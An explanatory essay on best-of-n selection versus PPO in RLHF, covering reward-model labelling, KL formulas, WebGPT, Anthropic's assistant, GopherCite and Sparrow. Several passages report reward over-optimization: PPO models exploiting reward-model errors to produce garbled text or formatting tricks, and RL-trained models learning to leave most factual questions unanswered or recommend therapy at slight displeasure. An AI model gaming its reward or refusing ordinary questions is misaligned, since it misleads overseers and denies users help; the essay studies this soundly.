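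On pairs of summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter base model, annotators agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with each other (77% ± 2% against 73% ± 4%). Across the training data, two annotators agreed 72% of the time. A majority vote of three annotators matched the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single annotator, but the team usually collected one judgement per pair so that it could cover more pairs. Dropping low-confidence judgements, or those from less reliable annotators, generally made the reward model less accurate.

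Agreement also depended on which summaries people compared. Researchers agreed with each other about 80% of the time when comparing a summary from the base model with one from the poster, and about 65% of the time when both came from the same fine-tuned model. Good summaries are harder to tell apart, so labels on selected outputs are noisier than labels on ordinary ones.

### The models and the loss

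OpenAI first trained the final language models, which had 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, to imitate the posters' own summaries. Each reward model started as a copy of one of these base models and was trained with the Bradley–Terry loss on single pairs. Annotators saw only two summaries at a time, so there was no need to group comparisons as OpenAI later did for InstructGPT's rankings. The researchers trained each reward model for one pass through the data, repeated this with 3 to 10 random starting points, and kept the version that did best on held-out comparisons. They then shifted its scores so that the reference summaries averaged zero.

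OpenAI used PPO to fine-tune models against the final reward models. Annotators preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large trained only by imitation. They preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter PPO model's summaries to the references about 70% of the time.

### Four generations of reward model

Each reward model trained on all the comparisons collected up to that point. The counts by source show how selected summaries entered the data:

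| Generation | Parameters | Total comparisons | New comparisons with a selected summary | How those summaries were chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3B | 10,790 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 6.7B | 41,914 | 4,192 | Best of 8, by generation 1 |
| 3 | 1.3B and 6.7B | 47,145 | 3,493 | Best of 8 and best of 63, by generation 2 |
| 4 | 1.3B and 6.7B | 64,709 | 4,179 | Best of 8 to best of 512, by generation 3 |

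The total for the last generation is slightly below the number of comparisons released. About 11,900 of them, or 18%, included at least one best-of-n summary.

The researchers trained the generation-1 reward model on reference summaries and ordinary samples. They then had a base model write eight summaries of each post and used this reward model to select one. Annotators compared the selected summaries with reference summaries (1,426 times), with ordinary samples from the same base model (1,376 times) and with samples from a larger model (1,390 times). All of these comparisons went into the training data for the generation-2 reward model, which the researchers used to select summaries for generation 3.

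Comparing winners with ordinary samples from the same model tests whether selection helped. If annotators don't prefer the winner, the reward model overrated it, and the label corrects the mistake. Comparing two winners trains the reward model to make finer distinctions. Annotators made 432 comparisons between best-of-63 and best-of-8 summaries in the third round. In the fourth, they made 582 comparisons between best-of-128 and best-of-256 summaries selected by the smaller reward model. Comparisons involving the largest selections were rare, and only 52 set a best-of-512 summary against a reference.

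Besides selected summaries, the data included strong outputs from PPO models. Nearly half of the new comparisons in the last round, 8,665 of 17,564, were between two summaries from the same PPO model. Stiennon and colleagues had no systematic plan for choosing sources of summaries and think a simpler procedure would probably do as well. To guard against possible drift in annotators' standards over the long collection period, they included comparisons of base-model summaries with references in most batches. Annotators' preference between the two stayed roughly constant.

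The project did not isolate how much the selected summaries contributed. Later reward models also had more and cleaner data and better training settings, and the researchers did not train one without the selected summaries for comparison.

### Why a scorer needs labels on its own winners

Best-of-n selection picks the answer that the reward model scores highest. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. The more answers there are to choose from, the more likely it is that the reward model greatly overrates at least one of them.

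Suppose that 2% of the base model's summaries contain a flaw that makes the reward model score them above all the sound ones. In random pairs of summaries, one is flawed and the other sound only 3.9% of the time, so the reward model could rank 96% of pairs correctly and still have this fault. But among 64 samples, at least one is flawed 73% of the time, and choosing the highest-scoring sample then returns a flawed summary.

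Having annotators compare the winners reveals the problem quickly. Out of 1,000 pairs of best-of-64 winners, about 398 will contain one flawed summary and one sound one, compared with about 39 out of 1,000 random pairs. The next reward model can then be trained on plenty of evidence against the flaw. The loop is repeated because the new model will have other faults, which will tend to show up in the next round of selection.

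If annotators labeled only the summaries selected by the reward model, its training data would contain few bad summaries, although it still has to reject the bad ones among the n samples. OpenAI avoided this by keeping the old comparisons in the training data.

High average accuracy can also hide large differences between sources. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced the project with openly available models. They counted 47 combinations of sources in the released training comparisons and 241 in the test comparisons. Their 6.9-billion-parameter reward model was right on 69% of the test comparisons overall, but its accuracy ranged from 63% to 77% between batches. A 1-billion-parameter reward model scored 51% on one batch, about the same as guessing. Some batches may have been harder for people too, so unfamiliar sources may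 not explain the whole spread.

### The distribution of the selected answer

We can work out how much selection changes the output by arranging all the possible answers to a prompt along a line from 0 to 1, in order of increasing score. Each answer gets a segment as long as its probability under the base model. Sampling an answer is then the same as picking a random point on the line and taking the answer whose segment contains it.

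Best-of-n selection picks n random points and keeps the rightmost. That point lies to the left of position u with probability uⁿ, so if answer y's segment runs from F⁻(y) to F(y), selection returns y with probability F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ. This is Pukdee and colleagues' formula for the best of N answers, but with the answers ordered by the reward model's scores, which may be wrong, instead of by an infallible judge.

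For the four answers used earlier, each with a base probability of one quarter, the segments end at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. With n = 4, the top answer has probability 1⁴ − 0.75⁴, or 0.684:

| Score | Probability under the base model | Probability under best-of-4 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.25 | 0.684 | 2.73 |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.254 | 1.02 |
| −0.3 | 0.25 | 0.059 | 0.23 |
| −1.0 | 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.02 |

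Only the order of the scores matters. If the top answer's score were 100 instead of 1.2, its probability of being returned would still be 0.684.

### From the distribution to a KL divergence

The KL divergence between best-of-n selection and the base model is the average, over selected answers, of the natural logarithm of the ratio in the last column. When every individual answer is very unlikely, the segments are so short that the line is effectively continuous. Selection then makes an answer at position u more likely by a factor of n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is the slope of uⁿ. Taking the logarithm and averaging gives

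$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n + (n-1) \times \text{average of } \ln u$$

The average here is over the positions of selected answers. For these, uⁿ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the logarithm of such a number averages −1. The average of ln u is therefore −1/n, and

$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This gives 1.2 nats for n = 8, 3.2 for n = 64 and 5.2 for n = 512. Once n is large, each doubling adds only about 0.7 nats, so moving further from the base model soon requires many more samples.

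The formula does not depend on the reward model or the prompt, so a scorer that gave every answer a random but fixed score would produce the same divergence as an excellent scorer. The divergence measures how strongly selection has favoured high scores, but it does not measure whether the answers are better.

Stiennon and colleagues treated the formula as exact, as did several later papers. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that when a model has a finite set of possible answers, the formula gives only an upper bound. In the four-answer example, the formula gives 0.636 nats, but the true divergence, calculated from the table's probabilities, is 0.590. The formula's result is too high because it treats points within one segment as different answers, so a move from the left end of the top answer's segment to the right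 end counts as a change even though the user sees the same text.

The formula's error can be very large. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with two equally likely outputs, one of them better. At most, selection can return the better output every time, so its distance from the base model never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula gives 5.2 nats at n = 512, and its value keeps rising with n. It is therefore unreliable for selection among yes-or-no answers or multiple-choice options.

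For long texts, the formula for the divergence can be almost exact. Beirami and colleagues prove that if no answer has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With n = 512 and no summary more likely than one in a billion, the bound is about 0.0005 nats. Lower temperatures concentrate probability on fewer texts and weaken the guarantee. Beirami and colleagues also propose an estimate based on how likely the base model was to write the selected answer, which followed the true divergence closely in their examples.

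### The same score by selection and by PPO

OpenAI used the same base models and reward models for best-of-n selection and for PPO training. Stiennon and colleagues report, without showing the data, that annotators judged the two methods' outputs to be similar in quality at the same average score. But the PPO models had moved further from the base model. The final PPO model with 6.7 billion parameters was 14 nats away, and the one with 1.3 billion was 18 nats away.

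In the last round, annotators compared best-of-8 summaries with those of a PPO model at 3.8 nats, best-of-64 with one at 9.4 nats, and best-of-512 with one at 19.0 nats. The two sets of summaries in each pair probably had similar average scores. If so, PPO moved about three times as far as best-of-n selection to reach the same score.

One likely reason is that selection changes little besides the score. Two summaries with almost the same score keep almost the same relative probability, whereas PPO can come to favour one of them for no benefit. In the four-answer example, best-of-4 raises the average score from 0.08 to 0.90 and moves 0.590 nats from the original model. The smallest move that reaches the same average is 0.572 nats, achieved by multiplying each original probability by e^(score/β). Best-of-4 is therefore only about 3% above the minimum. If another method moved three times as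 far to reach that average, most of its movement would come from changes that don't raise the score.

PPO can also move much further from the base model than selection can in practice. According to the formula, best-of-n selection would need about 3.3 million samples per post to reach 14 nats and about 180 million to reach 18. This limits both the gains and the damage from selection. When Stiennon and colleagues pushed a PPO model about 250 nats from the base model, using a generation-3 reward model, it wrote summaries that began like this: "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". The training comparisons for that reward model included only one PPO model, just 1.8 nats from its base, so they contained no evidence about text of this kind. Milder optimization had improved the summaries before further optimization made them worse, a pattern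 that OpenAI measured systematically in 2022.

The fourth generation did not solve the problem for everyone who used the data. In Huang and colleagues' reproduction, two of the 1-billion-parameter PPO runs ended about 50 and 85 nats from the base model. GPT-3.5, as judge, rated their summaries better than the references less than 20% of the time. Some of these summaries were whole sentences run together without spaces.

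The mix of labelled outputs may also favour either best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning. *WebGPT* (2021), which describes OpenAI's later system for answering questions with a web browser, suggests that the system's reward model may have been more robust to best-of-n selection than to reinforcement learning because most of its training data came from imitation models and best-of-n selection.

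### Selecting up to 2,048 summaries with different scorers

Best-of-n selection also gave OpenAI a way to compare scorers. Only the order of the scores matters, so different scorers don't need a common scale. With PPO, multiplying all the scores by ten would increase their weight relative to the KL penalty and produce a different model.

Stiennon and colleagues compared reward models with ROUGE, a standard automatic measure that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written reference. They tested the final reward models of both sizes and an earlier one trained on about three quarters of the data. For each post, they sampled up to 2,048 summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter base model, selected the highest-scoring summary under ROUGE and under each reward model, and asked annotators how the selected summaries compared with the reference.

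Selecting by ROUGE stopped helping at a smaller n than selecting by any of the reward models, and even at that peak annotators liked the selected summaries much less. Quality also appeared to fall faster after the peak. The largest n corresponds to a KL divergence of only 6.6 nats, so a scorer can fail well before the output has moved as far as it did in the PPO runs.

Even on ordinary comparisons, ROUGE agreed with annotators only about 57% of the time for pairs of summaries from the imitation-trained models, and about 50%, or chance, for pairs from the PPO model. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with annotators on 62% of the PPO pairs. Two annotators agreed with each other on about as many, 60%, though that figure has a margin of error of 6 points.

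### A preference for length

The reward models gave longer summaries higher scores, partly because the annotators preferred them. The fine-tuned models learned to write summaries close to the 48-token limit. After a statistical adjustment for length, the larger model's win rate against the references fell from about 70% to 65%, so length accounts for some of the gain, but not most of it.

To find out whether the reward models exaggerated this preference, the researchers asked annotators to improve existing summaries with small edits. Other people then judged the original and edited versions without knowing which was which:

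| Effect of the edit on length | People preferred the edit | 6.7B reward model preferred the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Longer | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| Shorter | 76.2% | 66.0% |

The reward model did as well as people when an improvement made the summary longer, but ten points worse when it made the summary shorter. So the model favored length more than the annotators did in these tests. Selecting the best of n samples adds to this effect, because a longer summary is more likely to be chosen even if the difference in score is small.

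The researchers added "What should I do?" to reference summaries from a part of Reddit where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model preferred the version with the added question about two thirds of the time, while the 6.7-billion-parameter model preferred the original 74.5% of the time. The smaller model may have learned to reward such questions from its training posts, most of which were about relationships, where these questions are common. Both models were good at detecting errors of substance, and the larger one preferred the original 97% of the time over a version that swapped the people's roles.

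Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by only about 1.8.

### Anthropic's selected dialogue answers

In 2022 Anthropic used best-of-n selection on a larger scale to collect comparisons for a general-purpose assistant. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to chat with a 52-billion-parameter language model. At each turn, the annotator chose between two replies, and the conversation continued from there. Annotators chose the more helpful reply in conversations about ordinary tasks. In a separate red-teaming task, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful reply.

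The data came in three parts:

| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best-of-n selection | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning | 22,000 | 0 |

Anthropic trained a reward model, which it calls a preference model, on the comparisons from the initial model. It then used this reward model to select the replies in the second part, usually from 16 candidates. One third of all comparisons came from this part, a larger share than OpenAI's 18%. Selection also slowed the conversations, because the system had to write and score all candidates before showing a reply. Annotators pointed this out, and Anthropic raised their pay.

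The selected replies filled a gap at the top of the score range. The final reward model scored them higher than the initial model's replies, and it scored the fine-tuned models' replies higher still. Higher-scoring replies were also harder to judge. The reward model predicted annotators' choices with 74% accuracy for replies from the initial model, 70% for selected replies and 67% for replies from the fine-tuned models.

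Bai and colleagues ran a controlled test of whether such data help. They trained one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons from the initial model and another on an equal mixture of all three sources, with about 15,000 from each. They then fine-tuned a language model against each reward model with the same settings. Annotators clearly preferred the language model trained with the mixture. Since the amount of data was about the same, the improvement must have come from what the annotators compared, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the selected replies from that of the fine-tuned models' replies.

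Bai and colleagues also tested answering users with the best of n replies. Annotators liked the replies better as n rose from 1 to 4, 16 and 64. By a rough estimate, the final fine-tuned models did at least about as well as best-of-64 selection.

The red-teaming data show what can happen when annotators label few good outputs. Only 2,000 of these comparisons involved selected replies, and annotators always continued the conversation with the more harmful reply, so the data contained many examples of what to avoid and few of a thoughtful response to a harmful request. At an earlier stage of the project, fine-tuned models often gave the same exaggerated answer to any sensitive question, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. Their harmlessness scores were near the top of the range in the training data, where the reward model had little data to learn from.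 Bai and colleagues planned to have annotators choose the best reply in future.

### Later tests of repeated labelling

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated labelling under controlled conditions. In each of four rounds, they sampled pairs of answers from the latest fine-tuned model, labelled them, trained a new reward model and fine-tuned again with PPO. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human annotators, so they could measure "true" quality at every step. The language model had 410 million parameters, and the reward models they trained had 70 million or 160 million.

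Over-optimization weakened with each round, but a little remained after the fourth, and most methods gained little after the third. Training each reward model on the data from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest data or a fixed-size sample, which supports OpenAI's decision to keep every comparison. But the simulated annotator had fixed preferences and never got tired, so later rounds may bring smaller gains with human annotators.

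Wolf and colleagues labelled ordinary samples from fine-tuned models, not best-of-n winners. *PILAF* (2025) tests several ways of generating answers for comparison, including best-of-n sampling, in a set-up that trains the language model directly on the preferences without a separate reward model. In the second round of training, best-of-n sampling led to the second-highest average reward. The paper's own sampling method gave the best balance between reward and distance from the base model, so the highest-scoring answers are not always the most useful to label.

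## Selection against reinforcement learning with one scorer: WebGPT

In 2021 OpenAI used the same reward model for best-of-n selection and PPO, and annotators preferred the best-of-n answers. The summarization project had also used both methods, but it compared their outputs at similar scores. *WebGPT* reports how much each method improved on the same base model, which makes it an unusually clear test of the two.

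### Answers with references

WebGPT answers open-ended questions, most of them from "Explain Like I'm Five", a section of Reddit where people ask for simple explanations. A GPT-3 model operates a text-only web browser by writing commands to search with Bing, follow a link, scroll, or quote a passage. After at most 100 actions, it stops browsing and writes an answer from the passages it quoted. OpenAI trained models with 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters to do this by imitating about 6,000 human demonstrations. Everything that followed built on these imitation models.

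Annotators then compared pairs of answers, each with its references. They considered accuracy, coherence and relevance, but the reward model was trained only on their final rating of which answer was more useful overall. They judged accuracy by checking whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported each claim, without doing research of their own. Even so, each comparison took about 10 minutes, so the project's 21,500 comparisons took roughly 3,600 hours. Two annotators agreed 73% of the time. The researchers warn that this procedure encourages a model to pick references that annotators will find convincing, even if they don't fairly represent the evidence.

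WebGPT used about 16,000 comparisons to train its reward model and kept the rest for evaluation. It treated a tie as a 50% label, whereas InstructGPT later discarded ties. The loss for a tie is therefore the average of the losses for a win by either answer. If the reward model scores two tied answers 0.8 apart, the loss is 0.77. The minimum loss, 0.69, occurs when the scores are equal, so training pulls the scores of tied answers together.

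### What annotators preferred

WebGPT used the reward model to select the best of 4, 16 or 64 answers from the imitation model, to fine-tune the imitation model with PPO, and to select among answers from the PPO model. For the models with 175 billion parameters, annotators preferred the best of 64 answers from the imitation model to a single answer from it 68% of the time. They preferred a single answer from the PPO model to one from the imitation model 58% of the time. Combining PPO with selection brought no significant benefit over selection alone.

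In the Bradley–Terry model, 68% corresponds to a lead of 0.75 points and 58% to a lead of 0.32, so selection gained more than twice as much as PPO. If these leads can be subtracted, as they can under Bradley–Terry, annotators would prefer a best-of-64 answer to a PPO answer about 61% of the time. Selection also stayed within 3.2 nats of the imitation model, while the PPO model ended about 12 nats away.

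Annotators preferred the best-of-64 answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. Reddit answers rarely cite sources, so for that comparison OpenAI removed the references from the model's answers and hired new contractors, who got only brief instructions. The researchers gave more weight to the comparison with demonstrators, because facts are hard to check without references and many Reddit questions get only a few low-effort answers. By the same Bradley–Terry arithmetic, the imitation model without selection would have beaten the demonstrators only about 37% of the time.

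### Why selection may have won

*WebGPT* offers four possible reasons for the result but doesn't test them separately. The simplest is that best-of-64 gets 64 attempts at each question and the PPO model gets one. This must explain part of best-of-64's lead, but not why PPO stopped helping when both models had the same number of attempts.

The researchers suggest two causes for that. Both methods optimize against the same reward model, so they may exploit the same errors. PPO also makes a model's answers less varied, so there is less to choose from when selecting the best one. In an extreme case, one model's answers might always score 1, while another's score 3 one time in five and 0 otherwise. The consistent model is better for single answers, averaging 1 against 0.6. With best-of-16, it still scores 1, while the erratic model averages 2.9.

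Selection also helps because a promising link may lead nowhere. A system that draws 64 answers can visit many more sites and judge the results afterwards, whereas the PPO model has to rely on one browsing session. But browsing can't be the only reason for the advantage, because the researchers found that the answer-writing phase explained slightly more of the variation in scores than browsing did, although it took far fewer steps.

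Tasks without a browser offer another check. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow*, used PPO and best-of-n selection as baselines for a method of their own. They built the imitation model and the reward model from the same language model, Pythia-2.8B, and GPT-4 judged the outputs:

| Method | Reddit summaries: win rate against references | Anthropic dialogues: win rate against preferred replies |
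|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 48.5% | 46.2% |
| PPO | 57.3% | 45.5% |
| Best-of-n | 58.3% | 49.0% |

Selection beat reinforcement learning in both cases, but by only one point on summaries. This fits the idea that browsing widened the gap in 2021, though the models were much smaller and the judge wasn't human.

Later work gives good support to the third explanation, that the reward model's training data made it better suited to selection than to PPO. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used 113 reward models for best-of-16 selection and 17 for PPO. A reward model's accuracy on the benchmark was a good guide to how well it selected answers. But PPO results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different line of models than the model being trained, or had learned from different prompts. In a summarization experiment in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for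 Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), PPO with a fixed reward model, as in the 2021 runs, stagnated, while a version that retrained the reward model along the way kept improving.

PPO also needs more tuning. Developers have to choose the size of the updates, the strength of the KL penalty and when to stop. OpenAI used human evaluations to compare only a couple of stopping points for the 175-billion-parameter model, and put less effort into tuning the smaller ones. A better PPO run might have beaten 58%, but by how much is unknown. Tuning also matters for the imitation baseline. Carefully choosing its temperature and number of training passes was enough to close much of the gap that OpenAI first saw between imitation and PPO.

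### How many answers are worth drawing

Developers with a fixed amount of compute per question can use it to run a larger model or to generate more answers from a smaller one. To find good combinations of model size and number of answers, n, the team needed to estimate quality for many values of n, but human evaluations were too expensive. It therefore trained a second, "validation" reward model on separate comparisons. The original reward model selected the answers and the validation model graded them, so that the original did not grade its own choices.

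The team also found a way to reuse samples. Four answers to a question form six pairs. Selecting the higher-scoring answer from each pair picks the top answer three times, the second twice and the third once. Averaging the validation scores with weights of 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6 estimates the quality of best-of-2 without drawing new pairs. The same counting works for any n up to the number of answers drawn. These estimates matched human preferences well up to n = 64, but the researchers expect them to become too optimistic at larger n, when selection starts to exploit the validation model's errors as well.

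Three combinations lay on the estimated efficient frontier, meaning that no cheaper option did better:

| Model size | Answers per question | Approximate compute (one answer from the 175B model = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 760 million | 4 | 0.02 |
| 13 billion | 16 | 1.2 |
| 175 billion | 64 | 64 |

The last column assumes that compute grows in proportion to model size and leaves out the compute used for scoring. By this estimate, the 13-billion-parameter model with 16 attempts needs only slightly more compute than one answer from the largest model, and gives a better result.

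The researchers conclude that it is usually efficient to select from several answers, but not from too many. Returns fall as n grows, because the best of 128 answers is rarely much better than the best of 64, and at some point a larger model is a better use of the compute. But enlarging the model also takes a lot of compute. Doubling the number of parameters raised the imitation model's score by about 0.09 points. At that rate, matching the 0.75 points gained from best-of-64 would take a model about 300 times as large, which would use about 300 times the compute per answer, compared with 64 times for best-of-64. This estimate extrapolates a noisy trend a long way, but it shows why even the largest model benefited from selection.

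### When training is cheaper

Whether selection or PPO is cheaper depends on the number of queries. If writing an answer takes g GPU-seconds, scoring it takes s, and training takes H GPU-hours, the costs are equal after

$$\text{queries} = \frac{3600\,H}{n(g+s) - g}$$

Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, uses a formula of this kind for image models. For a language model, suppose that an answer takes 10 GPU-seconds, scoring takes 0.5 and training takes 2,000 GPU-hours:

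| n | GPU-seconds per query | Queries until costs are equal | Time at 1,000 queries a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42 | 225,000 | 225 days |
| 16 | 168 | 45,600 | 46 days |
| 64 | 672 | 10,900 | 11 days |

Both methods need the reward model, so the cost of the human comparisons doesn't affect the choice.

The table assumes that a single answer from the fine-tuned model is as good as the selected one. In *WebGPT*, a single PPO answer was worse than the best of 64. A fairer comparison uses the n at which selection matches PPO. If the answers' scores are roughly normally distributed, the best of four gains about 44% as much as the best of 64. Annotators would then prefer it to the imitation model's answer about 58% of the time, the same as for PPO. On this estimate, a PPO answer was about as good as the best of four, so the table's first row applies and training breaks even only after 225,000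 queries. To get answers as good as best-of-64, an operator would have had to use selection however many queries there were.

Selection is therefore cheaper for a service with few users, and for a developer who expects to replace the base model or reward model soon, because fine-tuning would need a new PPO run after each replacement. Selection also lets an operator generate more answers for difficult questions than for easy ones. For a busy service with a stable model, fine-tuning is cheaper if its answers are good enough.

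### Stopping weak answers early

Much of the cost of selection goes into finishing answers that were never likely to win. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, reduce this waste by scoring answers before they are complete. In one example, they generated 1,000 answers to a prompt and scored each after 256 tokens. Dropping every answer that scored below the eventual winner at that point would have saved about 85.5% of the tokens and still returned the same answer. In practice no one knows in advance which answer will win, so the method has to use a rougher rule:

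1. Start more answers than the GPU has room to finish. This is possible because each answer takes up little memory at first and more with every token.
2. When memory is nearly full, score all the partial answers with the reward model and stop a fixed share of them, such as the lower-scoring half.
3. Continue with the rest, repeating the cut whenever memory runs short, and return the highest-scoring finished answer.

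With the language model Llama-3-8B, speculative rejection on one GPU reached scores that ordinary best-of-n selection needed 16 to 32 GPUs to reach. Some of that advantage may come from software, because the researchers wrote an efficient program for their own method and used a standard library for the baseline. GPT-4-Turbo also compared answers from speculative rejection and from best-of-3840 with answers from best-of-120. Averaged over three language models, speculative rejection won 66% of the time and best-of-3840 won 63%. With Mistral-7B, one of the three, best-of-3840 did better, winning 76% of the time compared with 69% for speculative rejection.

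The method depends on good answers scoring well early, but reward models normally learn from complete answers. A response that begins badly and recovers may be rejected. Gains were also smaller for a version of Llama already fine-tuned to follow instructions, because its answers were shorter and left less time to reject any. The method would be hard to apply to a system like OpenAI's browsing model, which writes its answer only at the end, so the reward model would have no answer to score before then.

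### What newer comparisons show

The 2021 result does not establish whether selection or reinforcement learning works better with current training methods. OpenAI stopped PPO on its largest model after 18 iterations, and had trained the reward model mostly on other models' answers. Later experiments have found cases where reinforcement learning is clearly better, and others where much of its apparent gain is not real.

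Bhatnagar compared one image from a model fine-tuned by reinforcement learning to the best of 16 from its base model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The reward came from an automatic check of the objects, colours and positions in each image, not from human preferences. When the same check selected the best of 16, the selected image was correct for 43.2% of prompts with familiar objects, compared with 54.6% for the fine-tuned model's single image. These figures came from two automatic judges, one of which resembled the reward and favoured the fine-tuned model.

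Human judges found a smaller gap. In two checks across all prompts, with a separate vision-language model making the selection, best-of-16 was 5.5 and 6.5 percentage points behind the fine-tuned model. The difference came from prompts that specified position. When a prompt asked for one object to the left of another, for example, people found a correct image among eight from the base model for only 52% of prompts, while the fine-tuned model's single image was correct for 92%. On the other prompts, three images from the base model were enough to match the fine-tuned model's one. Selection can only return an image that the base model has produced, and the base model rarely produced images with the correct positions until fine-tuning made them common.

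The same freedom lets a model learn tricks that its base model rarely used. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) optimized small language models against learned reward models, both by best-of-n selection with up to 256 samples and by a reinforcement learning algorithm called RLOO. They used two larger reward models as a proxy for true quality. By the end of reinforcement learning, 41% to 66% of the gain in score had no matching gain in quality, although quality levelled off and didn't collapse. In one pairing of language model and reward model, formatting accounted for 35% of this false gain. Selection showed no such effect, because it could choose only from the original model's answers.

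Reinforcement learning with another reward model taught the language models to avoid answering. One model left 67% of neutral factual questions unanswered, up from 10% before training, and another left 98% unanswered, up from 21%. They usually explained how to look up the answer instead.

Researchers have also followed up OpenAI's 2021 suggestion that reinforcement learning could prepare a model for selection. Ordinary training raises the average score of a single answer, but best-of-n selection depends on the highest scores. In *What should post-training optimize?*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) train models to maximize the expected score of the best answer. Doing this directly for best-of-64 would require about 64 answers to every training prompt. They generate far fewer and use the average and spread of the top-scoring ones to predict the best score in a larger set. In instruction-following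 tests, their models did better under best-of-n selection than models trained with GRPO, a widely used algorithm that optimizes for single answers. *InfAlign* (2024) instead transforms the reward before training and reports improvements of up to 3–8% in win rates with selection.

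## Declining to answer when the best score is low: GopherCite

Best-of-n selection always returns an answer, even when all n are bad. A system can instead reply "I don't know" when the highest score is too low. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) did this with GopherCite, a DeepMind system that backs each answer with a quotation from a web page.

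### Sixty-four answers with quotations

GopherCite sends the user's question to Google and gives the top pages to a language model with 280 billion parameters. The model writes many answers, each based on one page and followed by a word-for-word quotation from it. A reward model with 7 billion parameters scores each answer together with its quotation, and the user sees the pair with the highest score.

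Annotators marked an answer plausible if it was a reasonable reply, and supported if the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. Answers that met both standards counted as good. The reward model learned from about 33,000 comparisons and was also trained to predict whether annotators had rated each answer good.

The base model had learned from about 5,000 of its own earlier answers that annotators had rated good. DeepMind tested it, and a version with reinforcement fine-tuning, on 115 short factual questions from a collection called Natural Questions and 121 questions from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), the Reddit section that WebGPT used:

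| Method | Good answers, Natural Questions | Good answers, ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, one answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement fine-tuning, one answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Base model, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement fine-tuning plus selection | 74.8% (best of 64) | 66.9% (best of 16) |

The margins of error are 6 to 8 points. Human-written answers to the Natural Questions set, paired with Wikipedia passages, were good 83.5% of the time. As in WebGPT, adding reinforcement learning to selection didn't help on the factual questions, but it seemed to help on ELI5. Menick and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning made the answers less varied, and note that it used four times as many ELI5 questions as factual ones.

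### What declining gains and loses

GopherCite applies one score threshold to all questions. When it attempted only the 70% of questions with the highest scores, the share of good answers rose from 80% to over 90% on Natural Questions and from 67% to over 80% on ELI5. Thresholds on the language model's probability for its own answer worked less well.

The system also declines questions it would have answered well. If it attempted 100 factual questions, it would give 80 good answers and 20 bad ones. If it attempts only 70 of them and 90% of those answers are good, it gives 63 good answers and 7 bad ones. Declining the other 30 therefore prevents 13 bad answers but loses 17 good ones, which is worthwhile only if a bad answer does at least 1.3 times as much harm as a good answer does good. On ELI5, where the system makes more mistakes, declining 30 of 100 questions prevents 19 bad answers and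 loses 11 good ones.

A high score also doesn't mean an answer is true. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, annotators rated 59.3% of GopherCite's answers good, but only 22.2% were both truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Raising the threshold wouldn't reliably remove such answers, because annotators accepted them as supported.

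### Sparrow: one scorer for preference and one for rules

Later in 2022, DeepMind used two reward models together in Sparrow, a dialogue system described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022). For each turn, Sparrow writes four replies without searching the web and four based on search results. One reward model predicts which reply people would prefer. The other estimates the probability that a reply follows each rule on a list that includes not making threats and not offering financial advice. It was trained on conversations in which annotators tried to make the system break a particular rule.

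Sparrow returns the reply with the highest combined score:

$$\text{combined score} = \sigma(r - \bar{r}) \times (p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_m)^{1/m}$$

Here r is the reply's preference score, r̄ is the average preference score on held-out data, σ is the logistic function, and p₁ to p_m are the probabilities that the reply follows each of the m rules. The first factor is the Bradley–Terry probability that the reply beats one with an average score. The second is the geometric mean of the rule probabilities.

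The geometric mean gives little weight to a single violation. Suppose there are 23 rules, as in Sparrow's training. Reply A scores 2 points above the average but has a 90% chance of breaking one rule, while reply B scores 1 point above the average and certainly follows them all. A's combined score is 0.88 for preference times 0.90 for the rules, or 0.80, and B's is 0.73, so Sparrow would return A.

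The result also depends on the zero point, which doesn't matter when selecting with a single reward model. If r̄ were 3 points lower, the first factors would be 0.99 and 0.98, and B would win by 0.98 to 0.90.

Annotators judged whether replies that cited evidence were plausible and supported:

| Method | Plausible and supported | Gave evidence when annotators thought it necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted model, no selection | 70% | 70% |
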